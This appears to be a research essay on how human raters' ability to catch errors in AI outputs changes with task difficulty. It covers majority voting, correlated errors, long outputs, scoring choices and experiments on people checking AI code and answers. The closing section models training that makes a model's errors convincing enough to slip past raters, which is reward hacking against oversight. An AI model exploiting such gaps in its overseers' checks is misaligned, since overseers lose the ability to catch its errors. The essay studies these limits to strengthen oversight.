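Developers can also ask several people to rate the same output and accept the majority verdict. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two assumptions: every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, and the votes are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the (odd) number of voters grows.

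With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). When p is 0.6, the total is 0.648. When p is 0.4, it is 0.352, so the majority does worse than one rater alone. For any odd number of raters n, the formula adds up every way of reaching a correct majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

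With 101 raters who are each right 60% of the time, about 61 will be right on a typical item, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If individual accuracy is 50%, majority accuracy is also 50%, and if individual accuracy is 40%, majority accuracy is about 2%. Near 50%, a change of one percentage point in individual accuracy changes majority accuracy by about eight points.

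The table applies the formula to two of the invented declines from the first section.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, declining to chance | 95% | 85% | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Majority of 101 such raters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 58% |
| One rater, declining below chance | 95% | 82% | 64% | 45% | 31% |
| Majority of 101 such raters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16% | 0% |

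In both cases, individual accuracy declines gradually, while the majority's accuracy collapses within one level. The majority verdict hides the individual decline until shortly before the collapse. In the first case, individual accuracy falls from 95% to 61% while the majority's accuracy falls by about one point. A developer who kept the vote counts would see the split narrow from 95–5 to 61–39.

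When raters judge one output at a time, a majority vote's ability to detect errors collapses as soon as the individual detection rate drops below 50%, which can happen even when raters perform far better than chance. Raters with a d′ of 1 and a reluctance to object (c = 1) flag 31% of wrong outputs and 7% of correct ones, so a majority of 101 of them would approve practically every error. But if the raters erred independently, rejecting any output that at least 20 of the 101 flagged would catch about 99% of the errors and raise almost no false alarms.

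Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, observed this kind of failure in people. They analysed an experiment in which 57 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and the majority's miss rate rose as the number of votes grew from one to seven. When half the cells were cancerous, adding votes reduced misses. Epping and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias, shared by every student, towards answering "no" when targets are rare.

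### Correlated errors

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same output and often have similar training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes. It gives the example of a trial in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying, so most jurors will be wrong however carefully each one thinks.

Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time on straightforward items and 25% of the time on misleading ones. If 70% of the items are straightforward, average accuracy is 60%. The majority of 101 raters is right on nearly all the straightforward items and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy is 70%, compared with 98% if each rater were right 60% of the time on every item. If only 30% of the items are straightforward, average accuracy is 40% and the majority's is 30%, compared with 2% if all items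 were equally hard. When items differ in this way, voting improves accuracy much less, and the majority's accuracy drops much less as average accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches the share of items on which individuals are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are evenly split. If misleading items gradually become more common as difficulty increases, the majority's accuracy also declines gradually. Condorcet's cliff therefore occurs only if raters' accuracy falls to 50% on most items at about the same level of difficulty.

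People working beyond their competence can agree on a wrong answer. In *When majority voting fails* (2012), 30 workers translated each of five Chinese idioms, and the majority never chose the right translation. One idiom means attempting something beyond one's ability and failing, but 70% of the votes went to a literal translation about a dog that fails to draw a tiger. The idioms were chosen to trip up a crowd, so the results can't show how common such items are, but they do show that a wrong answer can win by a large margin.

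In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independence a panel loses when its raters' errors are correlated. A panel of k raters whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, which can never exceed 1/φ. Nine AI models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar models could not have raised that above 2.6. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

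Kohli also estimated that ten people's votes on this kind of task are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. At the same correlation, 101 people's votes would be equivalent to roughly 6 to 11. These estimates are probably too high, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority vote of 100 people. A mistake that most people share would count as correct, so this method cannot detect the shared errors that matter most for oversight.

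These shared errors can make a panel of AI models less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. When several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, but that errors are only slightly more similar on harder questions. If people's errors also became only slightly more similar as the work got harder, voting would lose little of its value, at least until most raters were more often wrong than right.

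### Length

Many outputs are long arguments or programs in which each step depends on earlier ones. If a rater has a 0.98 probability of following each step, independently of the others, the probability of following every step is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, for 20 steps and about 0.13 for 100 steps. This probability declines steadily with length, halving about every 34 steps.

The same formula shows a steep drop when plotted against the share of individual steps the rater can follow. A rater who follows 99.9% of steps has a 90% chance of following all of a 100-step argument. That chance falls to 37% at 99%, 13% at 98% and under 1% at 95%. A slight increase in the difficulty of each step could therefore put a long proof out of reach of a rater who can still check short ones.

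A rater has to follow every step to confirm an argument but needs to find only one error to reject it. The table shows the chance that a rater finds a single error at a random position, assuming they notice it whenever they follow the argument at that point.

| Length | Follows every step | Finds the error, can recover after losing the thread | Finds the error, cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 67% | 98% | 81% |
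| 100 steps | 13% | 98% | 43% |

Detection therefore depends heavily on whether a rater who loses track of the work can follow it again later. Longer work may also contain more errors. A rater who catches each error 30% of the time will find at least one of five in 83% of cases, so a long output with several errors can be easier to reject than a short one with a single error.

Researchers have mostly tested the independence assumption on AI agents doing long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's data fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. If the risk were constant, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. In METR's own curves it is between a quarter and a sixth, so the constant rate is at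 best an approximation.

Later evidence is less favourable to the multiplication rule. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. On the longest chains, the models' success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the separate tasks. Some of that gap comes from the design, because few of the tasks depended on each other and the grader did not check every earlier one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models' accuracy per step changed over a long task, and that they sometimes corrected their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the rule only as a baseline, since recovery raises the chance of success and one error can make the next more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that long runs tend to go either well or catastrophically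 wrong.

A similar split could arise among human raters. Suppose half of them know the field and follow 99.9% of steps, while the other half follow 96.1%. The average is still 98%, and multiplying that rate across 100 steps gives an estimate of 13% for the share of raters who follow them all. The true share would be 46%, because about 90% of the specialists and 2% of the others would follow every step.

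The chance of following a step may itself change with length, and a fixed probability per step would not capture that. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people caught wrong AI answers more often when the answers were of medium length than when they were short or long. Participants often deferred to the conclusion instead of scrutinising the reasoning. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested AI checkers on scientific papers. On a subset of 36 errors, the detection rate of OpenAI's o3 rose by 8.5 percentage points when it was given only the page containing the error. Two other models gained about two points, and a weaker one gained nothing.

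### The choice of score

A study's scoring rule can make gradual changes look like a cliff. In studies of people learning to track a moving target, researchers often scored them by the time they spent "on target", which requires a cut-off for how close counts. Bahrick, Fitts and Briggs (1957) showed in *Learning curves* that the arbitrary choice of cut-off could shape the learning curve and mislead theorists.

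The same argument came up in 2023 in a dispute about language models. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scores. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points, p⁵ rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%.

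Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and related models, using multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. With larger test sets, they also found that small models actually scored slightly above zero. In a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that digits are not really independent, but found that treating them as independent was accurate enough to reproduce the published curves.

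Those models are now long out of date, and later work showed that scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted performance against how well models predicted text and found that improvement began abruptly at a threshold, even with continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition from different random starting points and found that the results formed separate clusters, also on a continuous score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which jumps persist whatever the metric, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. In late 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested.

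The same reasoning should apply to human error detection, though this is an inference from work on AI models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a test converts a continuous score into pass or fail at a threshold. A rater's suspicion is such a score, and the rater's criterion is the threshold. Scoring a whole document adds another conversion. Suppose a researcher plants five errors in each document, and raters catch each error independently.

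| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 95% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Documents with all five caught | 77% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Documents with at least one caught | 100% | 100% | 99% | 83% | 41% |

A researcher who required raters to find all five errors in a document would report an early collapse. One who required them to find only one would report almost perfect performance up to the third level, followed by a rapid decline. Small samples can exaggerate the collapse. If raters catch 3% of errors at some level, they will miss every error in a 20-error test more than half the time.

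The right score depends on the purpose of the check. If a single missed backdoor is enough to compromise a system, finding four out of five is a failure, and the early collapse is real for anyone who relies on the check. If raters only need to reject faulty documents, finding one error is enough. A researcher who records which errors each rater found can calculate both scores and see whether the misses cluster in the same people or the same errors.

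## Experiments with people checking AI outputs

An experiment could settle whether error detection declines gradually or collapses by having the same people check correct and wrong outputs at many levels of difficulty. Most experiments so far compare two or three groups of raters, or two or three ways of helping them, at whatever difficulty the material happened to have. Each measures detection over a narrow range of difficulty, and the people and tasks differ between experiments.

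### Programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to build six small functions with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a planted error that passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent before handing the work over.

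In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's total. In the timetable task, the code had to merge classes that overlapped in the same room. It used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged classes when one started exactly as the other ended.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They recognised another four but failed to fix them, so the figures slightly understate detection. The share fixed rose with self-rated skill. The last column of the table below gives rough 95% confidence intervals, which treat each defect as an independent trial.

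| Self-rated skill | People | Silent defects resolved | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% | 5–45% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% | 26–54% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% | 33–79% |

These results compare programmers of different skill levels on the same errors. The steps between groups are fairly even, at 22 and 18 percentage points, which is consistent with a gradual decline. But the six beginners faced only 12 silent defects in total and resolved two. True rates of 35%, 35% and 60% would also fall well within the intervals, and would mean a jump between intermediate and advanced programmers.

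Individual results are a weak check on whether the average hides sudden changes. Six people resolved both of their silent defects, 16 resolved one and 14 resolved neither. If everyone had the same 39% chance on every defect, the expected numbers would be about 6, 17 and 13. The average therefore doesn't seem to mix people who catch everything with people who catch nothing. But each person met only two silent defects, often of very different difficulty, so an individual's detection could still drop suddenly as defects get harder.

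Results varied more between tasks than between participants. Nine of 12 participants (75%) resolved the billing defect, while one of 12 (8%) resolved the timetable defect. The rates for the other four tasks were 50%, 45%, 33% and 25%. Sorting the six tasks from highest to lowest rate doesn't show that detection declines steadily with difficulty, because any six tasks with different rates would show a decline when sorted this way.

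Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the gap is probably the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. Participants also spent longer on the timetable task than on the billing task (8.7 minutes against 6.1) but did far worse on it, so spending more time was not enough to ensure success.

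Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each check went wrong. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the supplied checks, often something generic such as rerunning the example in the task description or asking the agent to check its own code. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five more, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't see what it meant. This fits the all-or-none account of errors that depend on one fact. The program appears to work unless someone tests a charge together with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero but doesn't.

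Participants gave little sign of knowing when they had missed a defect. For 79% of missed defects, they submitted the work with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 on the timetable task, which almost everyone failed, and 3.83 on a task that half of them got right. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones.

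Detection also changed while the difficulty stayed the same. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the resolution rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. That rise is about as large as the gap between beginners and intermediates. If a study put the harder tasks later in a session, practice and wariness could easily offset the extra difficulty and produce a flat curve. The wariness may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from only six people.

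### When false alarms are counted

The skill differences above are in resolving planted defects, which can't be measured on correct code, so they could reflect either sensitivity to errors or readiness to suspect the agent. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both how often programmers accepted wrong assertions and how often they rejected correct ones. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks some rule. The study used assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for 26 short functions, one correct and one wrong for each function. Eighty-six Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, each judged ten assertions.

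They flagged 49.0% of the wrong assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, which means weak sensitivity and a mild reluctance to flag assertions.

Kaufman and Murali give both rates for five functions. They picked these functions because programmers' accuracy on the correct and wrong assertions differed either very much or very little. The d′ values below are calculated from those rates.

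| Function | Wrong assertion flagged | Correct assertion flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| common | 10% | 8% | 0.1 |
| has_close_elements | 18% | 23% | −0.2 |
| choose_num | 60% | 39% | 0.5 |
| any_int | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |
| match_parens | 82% | 82% | 0.0 |

Programmers could not tell right from wrong assertions about either "common" or "match_parens". They accepted nearly every assertion about "common" and rejected nearly every one about "match_parens", so their detection rate was very low for the first function and high for the second. Only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the individual values are rough, and the slightly negative one is not evidence of below-chance performance. Still, sorting these functions by detection rate would produce a steep curve that mostly reflected changes in the criterion.

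The function with the highest d′, "any_int", had a wrong assertion that left out a stated requirement that all the inputs be whole numbers. Ten other programmers, who talked through their reasoning, could spot this by comparing the assertion with the description clause by clause. The wrong assertion for "has_close_elements" looked satisfactory at first glance. It checked nothing when the function returned False, but it was wrong for a subtler reason. It excluded pairs of equal numbers, when it should only have stopped a number from being compared with itself. Standard measures of code complexity didn't explain why wrong assertions were harder to judge. Detection seems to depend on whether the error shows up in the comparison that people naturally make.

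Experience did not predict accuracy in this study, which conflicts with the skill gradient among the 36 users of the coding agent. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. An assertion is a one-line logic puzzle, and years of programming may not help much with those, whereas checking a whole feature draws on knowing what usually goes wrong. The gradient may also be partly due to chance, since the correlation was modest (0.34) and only just statistically significant.

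Programmers' confidence was again flat, averaging between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was right and whether or not they judged it correctly. When a comment explained only part of what the assertion did, they were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99) but no more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found something similar with an AI agent that operates a computer. With a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

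### Questions the model gets wrong

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a much larger study, with 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and included factual questions, conversations in which a model may be lying, and plans that might be unsafe for a robot to carry out. A committee of three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Other committees saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. For the rest, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

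The table compares unassisted committees with those that saw Sonnet's candidates. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the answer Sonnet gave when working alone. The middle column is calculated from the published figures.

| | All items | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Shown candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the committees missed more than two fifths of the model's errors that they would otherwise have corrected. Results with Gemini were similar. Accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong was 36.2% without assistance and 21.8% with it, while overall accuracy was two points higher with assistance.

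The drop in the first row from 76% to 36.7% when the model errs comes from selection, because the items that one model got wrong include more than their share of items that would mislead anyone. The unassisted raters never saw the model's answers, so its errors can't have misled them, and the drop doesn't show a collapse.

Suppose 70% of a set of two-choice questions are straightforward, and people and the model each answer them correctly 80% of the time. The other 30% are misleading, and people and the model each answer them correctly 20% of the time. People will score 62% overall. They will score 74% on the questions the model gets right and 42% on those it gets wrong, even though they and the model work separately. This is close to the real pattern, and it occurs without any change in people's or the model's ability.

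Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect. Shi and colleagues required reference answers to be at least 90% accurate. If 5% were wrong and the model answered all of those items correctly, those items would make up about 14% of its apparent errors, and every rater who judged them correctly would be marked wrong.

Comparing the two rows avoids most of this problem because the items are the same, but the raters differ. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate online study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so they treat the difference as observational. A fall of 16 points across thousands of items is unlikely to be noise, but part of it could come from differences between the groups of raters.

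The nearest thing to below-chance performance in these studies occurred when Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Raters who chose from the list then picked the right one only 11% of the time on the dataset about lying models and 16% of the time on a dataset about emotional conversations. The list had at most three candidates, so guessing would be right at least 33% of the time. Raters couldn't see the ranking, so the wrong answer must have seemed better on its merits. These items were again selected because the model's first choice was wrong, so they show that below-chance items exist but not how common they are.

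Results also varied widely between kinds of work. Both forms of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. On a set of factual search questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points. Assisted committees caught 81% or 85% of detailed unsafe plans, depending on the method, while unassisted committees caught 90%. Assisted committees were also more accurate on safe plans, which suggests that much of the drop in detection came from a greater readiness to approve plans.

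These results don't show how error detection changes as tasks get harder, because Shi and colleagues did not order the items by difficulty for people. The 36.7% is a single average across the items where the model fails. It is also hard to compare with chance, since some items had two possible answers and others asked for four true-or-false judgements at once.

### Deference at the edge of knowledge

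A 2022 study by Anthropic provided much of the early support for the idea that assistance could extend human oversight. People held text conversations with a language model and then answered multiple-choice questions. One set covered academic and professional knowledge, and the other covered long stories that participants had only five minutes to consult. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. The teams' confidence was much worse calibrated than that of people or models alone on the knowledge questions, but better calibrated than that of unaided people on the stories.

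In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) obtained the transcripts and looked at how the successful conversations went. On the knowledge questions, participants took an average of 4.5 turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, the opposite of what we would expect if they had succeeded by cross-examining the model. Accuracy was highest when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferring to the model if they didn't.

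The evidence for this rule is indirect. Hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes under almost any strategy. The rule also can't explain the results on the stories, where participants had no prior knowledge and conversation length made no difference. But it would explain the gains on the knowledge questions even if participants had no skill at checking. Someone who knows 60% of the answers and follows the rule with a model that is right on 75% of the rest would score 90%.

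Under the rule, oversight gets abruptly worse when questions go beyond the rater's knowledge. The table describes a rater who sees the model's answer to a two-choice question. The rater judges 95% of answers correctly when the question is within their knowledge, and either guesses or defers to the model when it isn't.

| | Within knowledge | Beyond it, guessing | Beyond it, deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
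| Wrong answers caught | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Correct answers rejected | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 75% of the time | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 95% of the time | 95% | 50% | 95% |

A rater who guesses catches some of the model's errors by chance. A rater who defers catches none, so detection falls from 95% to zero where the rater's knowledge runs out. The drop is abrupt because the rule only lets the rater check an answer or defer. With a strong model, the overall score doesn't show this drop, and accuracy in the last row is 95% on both sides of that point.

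As questions get harder, error detection drops sharply only if the rater's knowledge runs out at about the same difficulty for most questions, as with errors that depend on one fact. Otherwise, it declines gradually. In either case, errors from better models are harder to detect because they are more likely to concern things the rater doesn't know.

*Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* reports cases of people deferring to a model that was wrong. Before talking to a model about a mathematics problem, participants rated how confident they were that they could solve it alone. Some who gave low ratings then marked the model's wrong answer as completely correct. These are individual cases and don't establish a rate, but they occurred on problems that participants doubted they could solve, which is where the rule predicts that people will miss errors.

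Recchia and colleagues tested deference more directly with 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language that hardly anyone speaks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, were told it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

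GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants with the research questions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer.

They may still have caught some errors. Of the 48 answers, 36 were right and 12 wrong. A participant who caught six of the errors and rejected six or seven of the correct answers would also score about 74%, with a respectable d′ of 0.9. Participants' final probability estimates had moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, which suggests some sensitivity to errors.

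On average, the 20 minutes of research raised participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

That reasoning is sound within a rater's competence. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and the rater's research would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time. If the research finds no error, the chance that the answer is right rises to 94%. But if the research would expose a wrong answer only 5% of the time, finding no error should raise that chance to just 76%. A rater who doesn't know their research is that weak will still raise their confidence to 94%, so research will keep making them more confident on tasks where they can no longer detect errors.

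GPT-4's research questions did little to prevent this. Experts judged that only 39% of those it had written for its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. People did slightly worse in an earlier experiment by the same team, which used GPT-3.5 and had 192 participants. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who discussed the questions with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

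All these questions lay far outside most participants' knowledge. The experiments therefore show that people mostly agree with the AI when a task far exceeds their competence, but they don't measure how steeply error detection falls as tasks move beyond what people know.

### Planted and naturally occurring errors

To measure a detection rate, researchers must know how many errors there are to find, so they either plant errors or collect real ones that somebody has already found. Both methods leave out the errors that would be most informative about how well people detect errors in tasks far beyond their competence.

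In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries and gave its criticisms to people looking for flaws. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws, so without it they had missed at least a third of the flaws they could recognise when shown them. The result held both for ordinary summaries and for ones that people had written to mislead.

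McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in 2024. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model on those examples to criticise code. The model caught more of the inserted bugs than people paid to review the same kind of code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Shi and colleagues note that the critic improved individual reviewers but did not make the human–AI team better than the model alone.

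The contractors had to understand a program well enough to break it in a subtle way. Each inserted bug was therefore within at least one person's competence, and a curve built from these bugs stops at roughly the contractors' own level. The naturally occurring bugs had a similar limit. They came from code in which an earlier rater had already noticed a problem, so the test excluded errors that nobody had noticed.

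McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless", and it identified hundreds of errors, mostly in non-code tasks. The raters had missed these errors in their ordinary work. The count doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the data contained in total.

The newer studies share these limits to different degrees. Dissanayake and colleagues planted their silent defects, and each was simple enough to describe in a sentence. Kaufman and Murali used errors that models had made, but only in short functions whose correct behaviour three researchers could agree on. None of these experiments used a model trained to get its errors past these particular raters, and such training could change the curve again.

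### Difficulty in graded steps

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, come closest to measuring error detection across the full range of difficulty. They collected answers from models up to GPT-4 in five domains and placed the questions on a scale from 0 to 100% by how likely people thought an average person was to fail them. Difficulty depended on the number of carries in addition problems, the number of letters in anagrams, and the obscurity of the place in questions about cities. The other two domains were science questions, from school facts to graduate problems, and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. Participants, mostly non-experts, then judged each answer correct, incorrect or an evasion, or said they were unsure.

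People seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions, or to anagrams over a wider range of difficulty. An anagram can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters. In the other three domains, there was hardly any level of difficulty at which people reliably noticed errors, even among the easiest questions. People recognised that the hard questions were hard, yet they did not reject answers to them more often.

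This is the best available evidence for the fourth shape, in which the form of the decline depends on the kind of work. The difficulty scale is usefully independent of how well people checked, but it measures how hard a question is to answer. The anagrams show that this can differ greatly from how hard an answer is to check. For questions about obscure cities, the curve may look flat because most participants couldn't check even the easiest answers. A participant who has never heard of a town near Altea, in Spain, would find it no easier to check an answer about a slightly larger one.

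Zhou and colleagues focus on how often people take a wrong answer for a right one, but this measure also depends on how often the models are wrong. It can rise with difficulty simply because the models make more errors for people to miss. The participants also judged answers from models that are now several generations old and often made crude mistakes on simple questions. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the errors on easy questions may be different today.

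No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested people checking AI outputs across many graded levels of difficulty. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Students and staff at a German university solved four mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, with the option of using ChatGPT, and their accuracy fell from 95% to 81%, 67% and 48%. The decline is fairly even, but participants were solving problems rather than checking someone else's answers, and each wave of the study had only 21 to 36 people. Each level also consisted of a single problem from a different branch of mathematics, so a different choice of problems could have changed the shape of the decline.

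Having too few difficulty levels is a more basic problem than having too few participants. The psychometric function has four parameters, which three measurements cannot determine, however many people contribute to each. Suppose raters catch 90%, 70% and 50% of errors at three levels, with false alarms steady at 10%. A straight line fits all three points, but so does a sudden drop in the middle of the second level, with detection at 90% for half its items and 50% for the other half. At a fourth, harder level, detection would fall to 30% if the decline were linear, but might stay at 50% if the sudden drop had already reached its floor. Testing more people at the original three levels would make the percentages more precise but would not show which shape is correct.

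## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

A detection curve describes how well raters catch the errors a model was making when the curve was measured. Training on ratings removes the kinds of errors that raters catch and keeps the kinds they miss. The same raters can therefore be much worse at detecting errors after training, even if the questions are no harder.

### Filtering

The effect begins before any training, when a developer discards the outputs that raters reject. Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are wrong and raters reject 10% of the 70 correct ones, leaving 63 correct outputs.

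| Detection rate | Wrong outputs approved | All outputs approved | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 69 | 9% |
| 50% | 15 | 78 | 19% |
| 20% | 24 | 87 | 28% |
| 10% | 27 | 90 | 30% |

In the last row, raters reject wrong outputs as often as correct ones, so filtering doesn't change the share of outputs that are wrong. It would increase that share only if raters rejected correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

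Filtering also changes which errors remain. Suppose the 50% detection rate comes from 30 errors, of which 15 are crude and 15 are subtle, and raters catch 95% of the crude ones and 5% of the subtle ones. About 15 errors get through, and 14 of them are subtle. An equally good second rater would catch only about 10% of the errors that remain.

When questions are harder, more of the approved answers are wrong, even if the detection rate stays constant. Suppose raters catch 90% of wrong answers and never reject a correct one. The share of approved answers that are wrong is 9% if the model is right half the time, but 91% if it is right 1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relationship and checks it on mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-examined answers that a verifier had passed and found 28% of them wrong when the model had needed few attempts to produce a passing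 answer. The error rate rose to 35% and then 49% as the number of attempts increased.

### Why training can do worse

Training makes the approved kinds of output more common, while a filter chooses among the outputs a model already produces. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a model to imitate its approved outputs, so that each kind's share of the outputs grows or shrinks in proportion to its approval rate. At the start, 70% of outputs are correct, 28% contain crude errors and 2% contain convincing errors. Raters approve 90% of correct outputs, 15% of those with crude errors and 95% of those with convincing errors.

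| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that raters approve | 69% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Outputs that are wrong | 30% | 9% | 3% | 8% | 30% | 86% |
| Errors that raters catch | 80% | 60% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The raters never change, but their detection rate falls from 80% to 5%. By the third round it is below their false alarm rate of 10%, so they perform below chance on this model's outputs. Training helps a great deal at first by removing crude errors, but convincing errors then slowly displace correct outputs. The approval rate never falls, so a developer who watched only that rate would miss the decline in correct outputs.

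The results of the later rounds depend on raters approving convincing errors slightly more often than correct outputs. Convincing errors would eventually disappear if raters approved 85% of them, and would stay in constant proportion to correct outputs if raters approved 90%. *FAPO* (2025) reports something close to the 90% case. As a model's accuracy improved in training, the share of its solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

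When a model can't answer a question, however, it produces no correct outputs for training to reinforce. Training then replaces crude errors with convincing ones, even if raters would readily have approved the right answer.

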